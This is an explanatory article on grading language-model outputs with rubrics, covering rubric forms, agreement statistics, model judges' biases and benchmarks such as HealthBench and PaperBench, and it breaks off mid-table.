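# Grading criteria for model outputs: when a rubric anyone can check is enough, and when expertise or taste is needed

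## What a rubric is and how graders are compared

A rubric is a written set of criteria, often with points, for scoring a piece of work. A criterion might be "gives the amount of the refund" or "has a suitable tone". Teachers have long marked essays with rubrics, and developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now use them to score their models' outputs. The grader who applies the criteria may be an expert in the field, a person with no training in it (a lay grader), or another language model (a model judge, or "LLM-as-a-judge").

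*What's Wrong and What's Right with Rubrics*, an article from the American educators' association ASCD, traces the word "rubric" to the Latin *ruber*, red. Monks who copied sacred books began each major section with a large red letter, and "rubric" came to mean a section heading. Much later, specialists who scored school compositions borrowed the word for the rules that guided their scoring. Brown University's *Why Use Rubrics?* divides the modern classroom rubric into criteria, a range of quality levels and a strategy for turning them into a score. For language models, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) formally defines a rubric for a single prompt, so every question put to a model can have its own list of criteria.

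### Why some outputs need a grader

Many tasks come with an answer key. A program can check a sum against the right number, or run code to see whether it passes its tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for language models) from conferences held between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match. Only 17.1% used a model judge for any part of the score, and 13.0% used human ratings.

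There is no answer key for a reply to an angry customer, a summary of a contract or a short story. Two good replies to the same customer may not share a sentence. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, call such tasks "non-verifiable", meaning that no program can check exactly whether the model succeeded. Someone has to read the output and judge it, and experts are slow and expensive. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, name the cost of human grading as one of the main bottlenecks in testing models.

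Training makes the shortage worse. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes outputs with a high reward more likely. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that this worked well in mathematics and coding, where a program can supply the reward, but left a gap everywhere else. Rubrics became a way to fill that gap. Since no panel of experts could read every output of a training run, a model judge usually applies the rubric.

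### One email, three forms of rubric

Suppose a customer complains to a shop that her new kettle arrived cracked, and a model drafts this reply:

> Dear Ms Okafor, I am sorry that your kettle arrived cracked. We have refunded $42 to your card, and the money should reach you within five working days. You do not need to send the kettle back.

Chen and colleagues sort rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. Graders give one overall score under a holistic rubric, a score on each of several dimensions under an analytic rubric, and a yes or no on each of a list of narrow items under an atomic rubric.

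| Form | What the grader decides | Possible result for the kettle email |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic | One score, from 1 (rewrite it) to 5 (send it as it stands) | 4 |
| Analytic | A score from 0 to 4 on each dimension | Accuracy 4, completeness 3, tone 3 |
| Atomic | Yes or no on each item | Gives the amount of the refund: yes. Gives the waiting time: yes. Settles whether to return the kettle: yes. Explains whom to contact if the money does not arrive: no |

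Writing teachers have argued over the first two forms for decades. According to Stanford University's *Rubric Design*, a guide for its teaching staff, holistic scores may be more valid because they include the reader's real reaction, but they also depend more on the reader. Analytic rubrics make graders easier to train and more consistent. But graders may form an overall impression anyway and adjust the dimension scores to match it, and many readers believe that the traits of a piece of writing cannot be separated.

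The atomic form produces the most consistent grades. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of AI systems that write research reports, model judges matched human graders better by about 20 percentage points on a standard accuracy score when both answered yes or no than when they could also give partial credit. But dividing a rubric more finely does not always bring a grade closer to an expert's. Dev and colleagues had models grade school essays, once with a single holistic scale and once with that scale broken into weighted sub-criteria. With the sub-criteria, the average error of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 12% of the scale to about 16%, while that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

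Good atomic items take some care to write. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a system for generating rubrics in which each criterion should have an explicit pass condition, test only one requirement, and be checkable without outside references or the verdict on another criterion. "Apologises and gives the amount of the refund" tests two requirements, since a reply may do one and not the other.

Even a well-formed yes-or-no item can require a hard judgement. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a sample rubric for a refund request that includes the item "Agent showed empathy for customer's frustration". Two sensible people could disagree about whether the kettle email meets it, because one finds "I am sorry" sufficient and the other finds it curt. They would not disagree about "Gives the amount of the refund", which is a checkable criterion, meaning one that a person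 without special training can decide from the material in front of them.

### Deciding, writing down and applying

A rubric score depends on three separate jobs: deciding what counts as good, writing that down, and applying what is written to a given output. At the kettle shop, the owner might decide that customers want their money quickly and don't need a long apology. A support manager turns this into criteria, and a model judge applies them to ten thousand emails. An expert, a lay person or a model can do any of these jobs. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, a test built on medical conversations. In *RubricHub* (2026), language models write the rubrics.

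Model judges can be better at applying a good rubric than at writing one. *RubricBench* (2026) compares judges using rubrics they wrote themselves with the same judges using rubrics written by people. The judges did worse with their own rubrics, and extra computing time during grading did not close the gap.

*JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in model judges, also describes a case where people agreed about the qualities of two replies but not about which was better. All seven people said reply A was more hedged and reply B more direct, but two preferred A overall and five preferred B. Twenty-one language models also split on which was better, eight to thirteen. A rubric with criteria for caution and directness would have produced full agreement on both criteria without settling which matters more.

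A common working principle is that one can give a model any rubric that an ordinary person could apply. The principle deals only with applying a rubric. The doubtful cases are rubrics that take expertise or taste to apply, where taste means the ability to tell excellent work from merely competent work when there is no complete list of criteria.

In *How to Write Rubrics That Teach AI to Think*, Outlier, a company that recruits people to produce training material for AI, dismisses criteria that require prior expertise as "trivia questions". Its test is whether two graders working independently would give the same score. Anthropic proposes a looser test for a whole task, which is whether two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict. A criterion that only a tax lawyer could apply might pass Anthropic's test but would fail Outlier's.

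In a small trial, Dev and colleagues gave lay graders and models the same rubrics and directly compared both with experts' scores. Three administrative assistants graded 47 school essays, and three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded 48 answers on laboratory techniques. On the essays, GPT-4.1, which later models have long since surpassed, came closer to the experts' scores than the lay graders did, by 3 percentage points of the scale. On the biology answers it was closer by 1.5 points, a difference too small to rule out chance. The model also cost less than a thousandth as much as the lay graders. Three people per task is very few, but the result fits the first half of the principle. The biology answers also illustrate the second half, because the lay graders' scores differed from the experts' by an average of 19% of the scale, so a model that only matches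 lay graders is still some way from an expert.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated gradings, or different graders, agree. Validity is how well a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. A grader can be perfectly consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues apply validity to benchmarks, saying that a test of "intelligence" has high validity if a model that does well on it is in some sense intelligent.

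If a spelling test were used to measure writing ability, its reliability would be close to perfect, because any two markers would give the same pupil the same mark. But the test doesn't require pupils to make an argument, order ideas or choose words, so a dull writer who spells well would score higher than a better writer who makes spelling mistakes.

Essay graders in American schools and colleges disagreed badly for much of the twentieth century. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, gave 300 papers by college freshmen to 53 readers, including English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives, without giving them common criteria. The readers chose from nine grades, and 94% of the papers received at least seven different ones. Every paper received at least five. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, where 1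 means that their grades rise and fall together exactly and 0 means that the grades are unrelated. Five "schools of thought" explained most of the systematic differences in standards, but more than half of the variation was random or peculiar to one reader.

Testers had distrusted essays for this reason since at least 1912. Huot recounts in *Writing Assessment as a Field of Study* that the College Board, which runs admission tests for American colleges, dropped its essay test in 1941, and that much of the writing assessment of the 1950s and 1960s consisted of multiple-choice questions on grammar, usage and mechanics. English teachers protested that these tests contained no writing. Cooper's (1984) research review, *The Assessment of Writing Ability*, found that essay tests were often considered more valid, but their scores were typically far less reliable and could reflect such things as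 penmanship. Candidates who did well on one kind of test tended to do well on the other. The multiple-choice tests were therefore a useful substitute, at least for candidates who had learned grammar and composition together, though they may not be for someone who practises only grammar.

In the measurement tradition, reliability is a "necessary but insufficient condition for validity", a phrase that Huot quotes. If one grader gives the kettle email a 2 and another gives it a 5, at least one of them has misjudged its quality. If both give it a 4, they may be right, or they may share a mistake. Model judges can share mistakes too. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested the effect of rewording rubrics to make them clearer. On one of several sets of outputs, a collection of machine-written summaries, the judges agreed more with one another after the rewording, but their agreement with expert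 ratings did not detectably change.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It flatters graders whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. Two people who pass nearly every email without reading it will agree nearly always. McHugh, in an article in the journal *Biochemia Medica*, explains that the statistician Jacob Cohen devised his kappa to correct for this, after pointing out that graders who merely guess will still agree some of the time. The formula is

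κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each grader says yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse.

Say that a lay grader and a model judge each check 100 emails for the criterion "explains whom to contact if the money does not arrive":

| | Model judge: yes | Model judge: no |
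|---|---|---|
| **Lay grader: yes** | 70 | 10 |
| **Lay grader: no** | 5 | 15 |

They agree on 70 + 15 = 85 emails, so pₒ is 0.85. The lay grader's answer is yes for 80% of the emails and the model's is yes for 75%. By chance, both answers would be yes for 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 of them and no for 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, so pₑ is 0.65. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. Researchers often call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and those from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", but the two statisticians who proposed these labels based them on their own opinion.

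Correcting for chance agreement can make the gap between two results look much larger. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model judge and two of the paper's authors agreed on 89.3% of 664 yes-or-no rubric items, with a kappa of 0.76. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three model judges voted on which of two outputs was better overall, and their majority matched the human majority 69.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30. These figures imply a chance agreement of roughly 55% in both studies. Agreement on the narrow items was therefore about three quarters of the way from chance to perfect, while agreement on overall quality was less than a third of the way. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

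Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a hospital checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, yet a version of kappa for more than two raters was only 0.027. Because chance alone predicts almost complete agreement in such cases, a few mismatches can bring kappa close to zero. Reporting both percent agreement and kappa is safer.

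You can't tell from either number which grader is stricter. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, the model judges were much stricter than people. They agreed 89–98% of the time when people marked a rubric item as unmet, but only 22–49% of the time when people marked one as met.

Researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, to compare graders' scores on a scale or their rankings, such as those from comparative judgement (repeatedly choosing the better of two works). It replaces each grader's scores with ranks and measures how closely the two orders match, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If an expert ranks five emails 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a model ranks the same emails 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4, and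 ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Because only the order counts, a judge who gives every email two points less than the expert still has a ρ of 1. The lower scores don't matter when choosing the best of several drafts, but if the pass mark is 4, the judge will fail emails that the expert scored 4 or 5.

Any of these figures should be read alongside the same figure for human graders. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five model judges with three people on the same set of answers to questions about culture. For the quality of the answers, the correlation between models and people was 0.418, which is 88% of the 0.474 correlation among the people themselves. On two rubrics that were more subjective, applied to the same answers, the models reached 58% and 66% of the human level.

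## How a model grades with criteria anyone can check

### One grading, step by step

The developer gives a model judge the task, the output and the criteria in one prompt, and asks for the verdict in a fixed format that an ordinary program can read. For the kettle email, the prompt contains the customer's complaint, the draft reply and a list of items such as "gives the amount of the refund". Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used a typical prompt, which contains a conversation, one criterion and the instruction to return only "true" if the output meets every part of the criterion and only "false" otherwise. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, also let their judges explain a verdict or say that they could not assess the item.

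The developer can send one criterion per request, or send the whole rubric and get back a list of verdicts. For the three main judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, separate requests cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as a single request, even though each one repeats the task and the output being graded.

A program then combines the verdicts:

score = Σ(w × v) / Σw

Here w is an item's weight, and v is 1 if the verdict is yes and 0 if it is no. A penalty is an item that describes a fault and has a negative weight. The sum of weights in the denominator excludes penalties, so a reply with every merit and no fault scores exactly 1.

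Suppose the kettle shop uses the five items below. A second draft of the email adds a phone number for late refunds but also asks for the order number, which the customer had already given in her complaint.

| Criterion | Weight | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the amount of the refund | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the waiting time | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Settles whether to return the kettle | 2 | 1 | 1 |
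| Explains whom to contact if the money does not arrive | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Asks for information the customer has already given | −3 | 0 | 1 |

The first draft scores (4 + 2 + 2) / 10 = 0.8 and the second (4 + 2 + 2 + 2 − 3) / 10 = 0.7. The judge only marked each criterion 1 or 0. The shop set the weights, deciding that a needless question does more harm than a phone number does good. With a penalty of 1 instead of 3, the second draft would win by 0.9 to 0.8.

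Some developers require an output to meet every criterion. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) reports results under this rule for a test of how well models follow long, detailed instructions. In June 2026 the best of 18 models met all the criteria on 40.4% of the tasks. Small failure rates compound, so a model that meets each of 20 criteria 95% of the time will meet all 20 only 36% of the time, if its failures are independent. A judge's mistakes also matter more, because one wrong "no" fails the whole output, whereas in a weighted average it lowers the score only by that item's weight.

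### The argument for the principle

To decide a checkable criterion, a person needs only to be able to read and to know what nearly everyone knows. Current language models can read and have at least that much common knowledge, so they should be able to decide it too. A model doesn't have to know why a good reply gives the waiting time, because whoever wrote the rubric has already settled that.

Researchers applied much the same reasoning to people before they applied it to models. In 2008 Rion Snow and colleagues paid untrained workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to do five simple language tasks that experts had already done, such as rating the emotion in a news headline. One worker was usually less reliable than one expert, but on the emotion task the average of about four workers matched an expert. In 2022 DeepMind wrote 23 rules for its chatbot Sparrow,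 including a ban on pretending to be human. Raters checked conversations against one rule at a time, and DeepMind trained a model to predict their judgments.

In OpenAI's rule-based rewards method, from 2024, a language model judged whether short statements were true of a reply to an unsafe request, for instance that the reply contained an apology or was judgemental towards the user. OpenAI used the combined judgements as part of the reward in safety training. Chen and colleagues class this method as an atomic rubric.

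A model may be able to check a criterion and still not do so reliably. Pombal and colleagues had twelve models from around 2025 check whether texts followed instructions such as "no commas", for which a program can establish the right answer. The models were correct on only 81% to 91% of the items. Anyone can check a text for commas, but the work is tedious and easy to get wrong, so a program should do it. Model judges are better kept for items that require understanding, such as whether the kettle email settles the question of returning the kettle.

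### What the judge must have in front of it

Even a careful reader can't apply a simple criterion if the evidence is missing. No one can check "Refunds the full price" from the kettle email alone, because the email doesn't contain the price. A clerk at the shop would look up the order, but a model judge sees only its prompt, so the developer has to include the order record there or give the judge a way to search for it.

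Sometimes the evidence is too long for the grading model to read. Dev and colleagues wanted to grade records of AI agents at work, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Prometheus, an open model trained specifically for grading, could take in only 4,096 tokens, so the researchers had to choose a different model as their point of comparison for that test.

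The wording must also have only one reasonable reading. Mehta and colleagues describe a criterion that a poem should "avoid alliteration". The judge failed a poem for the words "his heart", but the person who wrote the criterion had meant the deliberate repetition of stressed opening consonants. Once the criterion included that definition, the two agreed. Examples inside a criterion cause similar trouble. If an item reads "recommends home care, such as rest and fluids", it is unclear whether a reply that mentions only rest should pass. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) used a grading prompt with a general rule that a reply passes if it addresses the main requirement, even if it leaves out some of the examples.

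Human graders may share conventions that nobody wrote down. Rao and Callison-Burch gave model judges a set of five-level scales for essays by learners of English. Human raters had placed 36.3% of their ratings in the top two levels, but none of the three main language-model judges placed more than 4.2% there. The researchers suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the scales, though they proposed this only after seeing the errors. A fourth model, trained to return probabilities for a fixed set of answers, did much better with the same scales, for reasons nobody has explained. It matched the human ratings about as often as the raters matched one another.

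Rao and Callison-Burch propose giving the same scales to untrained people, which would test the working principle directly. If those people were as strict as the models, the scales would be at fault, and the models would be applying them as an ordinary person does.

Finally, the prompt must supply any facts that an ordinary person wouldn't know. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, measured how much this matters using 24 open questions from Taiwanese national examinations, in subjects from civics to chemistry. Two inexpensive models, each at three settings for how much it reasoned, wrote answers and then graded all of them. They graded using marking criteria and, where the examiners had published one, an official answer.

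With this help, the choice of judge hardly affected the scores. Differences between judges explained 0.2% of the variation in scores, and differences between answers explained 95.6%. Two much more expensive models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave practically the same scores as the cheap ones.

Lin then removed parts of the rubric for twelve of the questions and measured how closely the judges' scores agreed, on a scale where 1 means that the judges are interchangeable. Agreement was 0.880 with the full rubric and about the same, 0.888, when Lin removed the criteria but kept the official answers. When Lin removed the official answers too, agreement fell to 0.628 and the average score rose by 7.4% of full marks. Judges could still separate good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question, which they could solve themselves, but they did much worse where they could check an answer only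 against the official one.

The study shows that the judges were consistent, but not whether an examiner would have agreed with them, because no human marked these answers. It is somewhat reassuring that the judges gave every blank answer zero and gave the official answers 99% of full marks on average, but answers at the two ends of the scale are the easiest to grade.

Mehta and colleagues recommend putting the answer in the criterion, so that the judge can compare the output with it instead of having to recall the answer. For example, it takes a lawyer to check "Names the correct deadline for appeal," but anyone can check "States that the deadline for appeal is 30 days after the decision" once someone with legal knowledge has supplied the figure.

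### RAND's comparison of automatic graders

Dev and colleagues' study for RAND, published in April 2026, tested whether elaborate ways of prompting a judge bring it closer to experts. The essays and biology answers on which they compared models with lay graders were two of its four tests:

- **School essays.** The study used 235 argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. Two or three trained scorers had given each a single grade from 1 to 6.
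- **Biology answers.** A small language model had written 48 answers about laboratory techniques. Three biologists with doctorates graded them against lists of 1 to 22 items.
- **DNA orders.** AI agents had tried to order a DNA sequence through a supplier's software. A biologist with a doctorate scored each attempt from 0 to 6.
- **Harmful requests.** The researchers took 596 replies to requests for harmful material. Three people had each decided whether the model complied, and adding their votes gave a score from 0 to 3.

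The judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, a smaller version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the simplest method, the judge read the experts' rubric in one prompt and returned a score. The second method split the grading into parts. For the biology answers and DNA orders, the judge received each rubric item in a separate prompt. For the essays and harmful requests, a model first broke the overall scale into weighted sub-criteria. In the third method, a model rewrote the rubric, adding an expert persona, detailed decision rules and worked examples. In the fourth, a program called DSPy searched for the prompt that gave the smallest errors on artificial examples.

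The table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from the experts' scores, as a percentage of the scale.

| Test | Whole rubric, one prompt | Graded in parts | Rewritten by a model | Tuned by a program | Lay graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 15.9 |
| Biology answers | 12.0 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 18.7 |
| DNA orders | 3.8 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 18.8 | – |
| Harmful requests | 9.8 | 23.5 | 43.6 | 46.9 | – |

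Across all five judges and four tests, the single prompt had the lowest error, or tied for it, in 15 of 20 cases. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, especially on the essays. RAND's headline claim that this method cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points comes from comparisons with weaker judges, namely an old version of Prometheus on the harmful requests and the smallest GPT-4.1 model on the DNA orders.

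Dev and colleagues offer two explanations for the ranking that they did not test: a longer, more detailed rubric can add noise, and the tuning program fitted its prompts to artificial examples that did not resemble the real ones. Some results look more like breakdowns than noise. With the rewritten rubric for harmful requests, four of the five judges had almost the same error, close to 44%, which would happen if the new prompt led them all to give nearly every reply the same score. The single prompt may also have succeeded because the experts had used the original rubric, so a judge with a rewritten one was working to a slightly different standard.

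The smaller judges graded the biology answers more accurately when they were given each item separately. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, and the errors of the two small OpenAI models fell by about two to three points. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did better when given the whole list. Dev and colleagues think that small models struggle to track many criteria at once. If so, separating the items would matter less as small models improve.

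The model was much cheaper than the lay graders. Each lay grader spent about five hours on 47 essays at $60 an hour, or $300. GPT-4.1 graded the same number in ten seconds for $0.19. Grading a set of biology answers cost $240 with a lay grader and $0.16 with the model. Even at typical crowdsourcing wages, people would cost about 400 times as much as the model. These figures leave out the cost of the experts, whose scores were needed to measure the accuracy of both the lay graders and the model.

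### How finely to split a criterion

In the RAND results on essays and harmful requests, a language model divided the rubric into narrow items, and a program set their weights using artificial examples. A careful human author might divide the same rubric better, so these results may not count against narrow items in general.

Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI had experts write 1,559 criteria for 75 tasks, with 10 to 40 criteria per task. Surge AI sells such expert-written data, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that experts should write rubrics. Mehta and colleagues recommend splitting criteria only down to the smallest unit that means something by itself. This advice is still worth considering because it goes against the usual rule that each criterion should be as narrow as possible.

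In the rubric for the kettle email, "States that the refund is $42" could be split into three items: the reply mentions a refund, it gives a sum in dollars, and the sum is 42. A reply that promised $24 would then get two points out of three even though it misleads the customer, while it would get none if the criterion were kept as one item.

Mehta and colleagues report that a small model improved after training on their rubrics, but they did not test this advice on its own. The rubrics followed all of their recommendations at once, and they do not establish which ones helped.

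They also describe a way to test each criterion before using it. The rubric writer drafts the criterion, grades a sample output by hand and checks that the judge agrees. The writer then edits the output so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. For the refund item, the writer would change $42 to $24 in the email. If the judge still answers "yes", it is probably checking for a refund and ignoring the amount.

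### Mistakes on easy items

Rewording a rubric can change a model's verdicts even when the author meant to keep the standard the same. RAND's rewritten rubrics are the clearest measured example, although they changed much more than the phrasing of one item. The rewriting made almost no difference for GPT-4.1 on the essays but more than quadrupled its error on the harmful requests, which would have been hard to predict from reading the two prompts. The practical remedy is to retest after any rewording, by changing the output and checking whether the verdict changes accordingly.

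The verdict on one rubric item can depend on the other items in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference* measured this with small open models. Qwen3-32B changed about 11% of its verdicts on medical conversations when it judged all the items together instead of one at a time. Since a conversation could have up to ten items, only 36% of the conversations kept the same verdict on every item. The models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when given an identical request again, so chance variation was not the cause.

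The order of the criteria alone had a large effect on a test with scores from 0 to 4. When the criteria were shuffled, Qwen3-14B gave the same full set of scores for only 26% of the answers. Adding criteria from unrelated conversations also changed scores.

Sending one item per request stops the items from interfering with each other. It makes the verdicts more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. With GPT-4.1's verdicts as the reference, Qwen3-32B did slightly better with separate items (83.0% agreement against 81.5%), but the smaller Qwen3-8B did worse (72.9% against 77.3%). RAND found the reverse pattern, with small judges gaining from separate items. The developer therefore has to measure the effect on accuracy for the particular judge. If the developer sends the whole rubric at once, keeping the same items in the same order at least treats every output the same way.

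*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of twelve models that scored essays, found no clear evidence that the models were more likely than people to let an overall impression influence their scores on separate dimensions.

**Strictness.** The same study found much larger differences in how strictly the judges graded. On the 1,000-point scale of Brazil's national school-leaving examination, the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart. A new version of the same model could shift its scores by as much as 133 points. Essay grades take more judgement than yes-or-no items, so the shifts may be smaller on checkable criteria. But a developer who changes the judge halfway through a comparison could mistake a change in strictness for a change in output quality. Using one version throughout avoids this. If the provider withdraws that version, the developer should have the new judge regrade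 some old outputs to measure the difference.

**Leniency towards its own output.** Pombal and colleagues measured how often a judge marked a criterion as met when the output had definitely failed it. They compared each judge's rate for its own outputs with its rate for those of unrelated models. On simple instructions such as "no commas", Qwen3-235B was 30% more likely to make this error on its own outputs. The estimate for GPT-5 was 47%, but it was based on so few failures that it could have been chance.

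The bias was much stronger when the judges had to decide whether a computer program would pass a given test. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass a failing program when the program was its own. Both numbers in this ratio are small, since GPT-5 was right on 97% of all items. The ratio was also high partly because GPT-5's rare failures were hard to spot. When the researchers grouped programs by how hard they were to judge, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups.

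On the medical conversations of HealthBench, GPT-5 favoured its own answers by more than 4 points out of 100, and the small Gemma-4B favoured its own by almost 11. This leniency was more likely on items that describe a fault, like the penalty in the kettle rubric, than on items that describe a merit. But Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more harshly than those of other models.

Hiding the name of the model that wrote the output does little to reduce the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), where judges ranked medical answers, hiding the names removed only about 8% of it. Using a judge from a different family of models is safer. Lin found no sign of the bias among judges that had a full marking scheme, but compared only two models, so the result is weak evidence.

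**Shared mistakes.** Another common precaution is to have several models vote. *GIM* (2026), a test whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, uses five judges for every answer. In Pombal and colleagues' experiments, a majority vote among five families of models reduced the leniency without removing it, and was at least as accurate as its members. A panel is less useful against mistakes that all its members make. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the errors one judge was most confident about. In 96% of these cases, three language models had given the same wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if their errors had been independent. A panel's middle verdict was never clearly more accurate than its best member's. Even when model judges agree, a person still needs to read some of the outputs to find the errors they share.

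## How far expert knowledge can be written into criteria

Before grading starts, an expert can study a task, decide what a good answer must contain, and list those items for someone else to check. This is easy for a fact like the deadline for an appeal, which a lawyer can supply once for every grader. "Safe medical advice" is harder to turn into a criterion because it depends on many facts and on who is asking.

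### Turning "safe advice" into items

Suppose a parent writes to a chatbot at nine in the evening: "My seven-week-old has a temperature of 38.6°C but is feeding normally. Can I wait until the morning?" A lay grader could do little with the criterion "gives safe advice". Advice to keep the baby comfortable and ring the doctor in the morning sounds sensible, and for a seven-year-old it might be. A physician knows that a fever of 38°C or more in a baby under three months needs prompt medical assessment, because a serious infection at that age may cause no other symptom. The physician could turn that knowledge into these items:

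| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the parent that a doctor must see the baby tonight | +10 |
| Gives the baby's age as the reason | +4 |
| Tells the parent to call an ambulance if the baby has trouble breathing | +3 |
| Suggests that normal feeding makes it safe to wait | −8 |
| Recommends ibuprofen | −6 |

Anyone who can read the reply can check all five items. But the list gives only the physician's conclusions about one baby, without the reasoning behind them. If the baby were seven months old, the first two items might be wrong, and a lay grader would have no way of knowing. Each new question therefore needs a new list.

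The list also covers only what the physician thought of. A reply could earn all 17 points and still suggest honey to soothe the baby, because no item mentions that honey can cause botulism in infants. Another reply could put the advice to see a doctor after eight paragraphs of reassurance and lose no points. A third could tell the parent to immediately phone an out-of-hours nurse, who would arrange for a doctor to see the baby. Many physicians would accept that, but a strict grader might fail it on the first item.

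Rubric items can be developed from experts' verdicts on real cases. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, did this at the investment company Vanguard to grade a model that rewrites users' questions as search queries. Experts looked at about 100 rewrites, scored each from 0 to 2 by whether the search had found an answer, and explained why. They kept raising the same four points, such as whether the rewrite had kept the names and dates in the question. These became four weighted criteria for a model judge.

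Before using the rubric, Bansal and colleagues checked that the judge's scores ranked strong and weak rewrites in the same order as the experts did. They had held out the experts' scores for this check, but the cases came from the same sample as the criteria, so it is a weak test of how the rubric would do on new cases.

### HealthBench and PaperBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the largest well-known attempt to write physicians' judgement into criteria. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each item carries positive or negative points, as in the kettle rubric. Physicians wrote most of the items to apply to only one conversation each. Another 34, the "consensus criteria", apply across many conversations and cover general matters, such as whether a reply asks for missing information or directs emergencies to hospital.

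*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade 3,474 of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. It applied 41,180 rubric items, 85% of them specific to one conversation. About 70% of the items described something the answer should contain, and 30% something it should avoid. The typical summary was graded on 12 items.

The usual judge is GPT-4.1. To test it, OpenAI had physicians apply the consensus criteria to 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, a reply and one criterion, and compared their verdicts with the model's. The measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the model's "met" verdicts that the physician also gave with the share of the physician's "met" verdicts that the model also gave, and the score for "not met" works the same way. Like kappa, macro-F1 gives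 little credit for always choosing the more common verdict. Physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, but a judge that always answered "met" would score only about 0.44.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 as a judge, which is about as well as physicians agree with each other. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a newer judge, Google's open model Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.698 against the physicians' labels, while the physicians scored 0.672 when each was compared with colleagues who had graded the same case.

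That is good evidence that a model can stand in for one physician in applying the consensus criteria. It doesn't cover the conversation-specific items, which account for most of a HealthBench score. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the specific items and stricter on the consensus criteria. At least one of the two models must therefore be misapplying some of the specific items, even though these name particular content, which might be expected to make them easier to judge. Without physicians' verdicts, we can't tell which model is wrong.

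A newer model does not necessarily grade more like physicians either. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar Chinese medical test, compares GPT-5.1 with a judge that the test's developers had aligned with physicians' verdicts. For each of the 11 models tested, GPT-5.1 marked fewer items as met than that judge did.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) provides rubrics for a task that would take an expert days, in which an AI agent receives a machine-learning paper and has to write code from scratch that reproduces its results. The researchers chose 20 papers from a leading conference and wrote each rubric with one of the paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper. They started with the general requirement that the agent had reproduced the paper's main contributions, then split it repeatedly until an expert who knew the paper could check each piece in under 15 minutes. This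 produced 8,316 pass-or-fail items, an average of more than 400 per paper.

The items form a tree, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the parts below it. If the main experiment has a weight of 3 and scores 0.5, and a side experiment has a weight of 1 and scores 1, the branch containing both scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.625.

Most of these items are far from checkable by a lay person. One requires code that makes predictions with a particular model on a particular test set and grades them by exact match. The authors' knowledge has gone into choosing what to check, but the checking still takes a programmer. The quality of the judge therefore mattered a great deal. Starace and colleagues graded five attempts by hand and compared several OpenAI models with their verdicts:

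| Judge | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | – |
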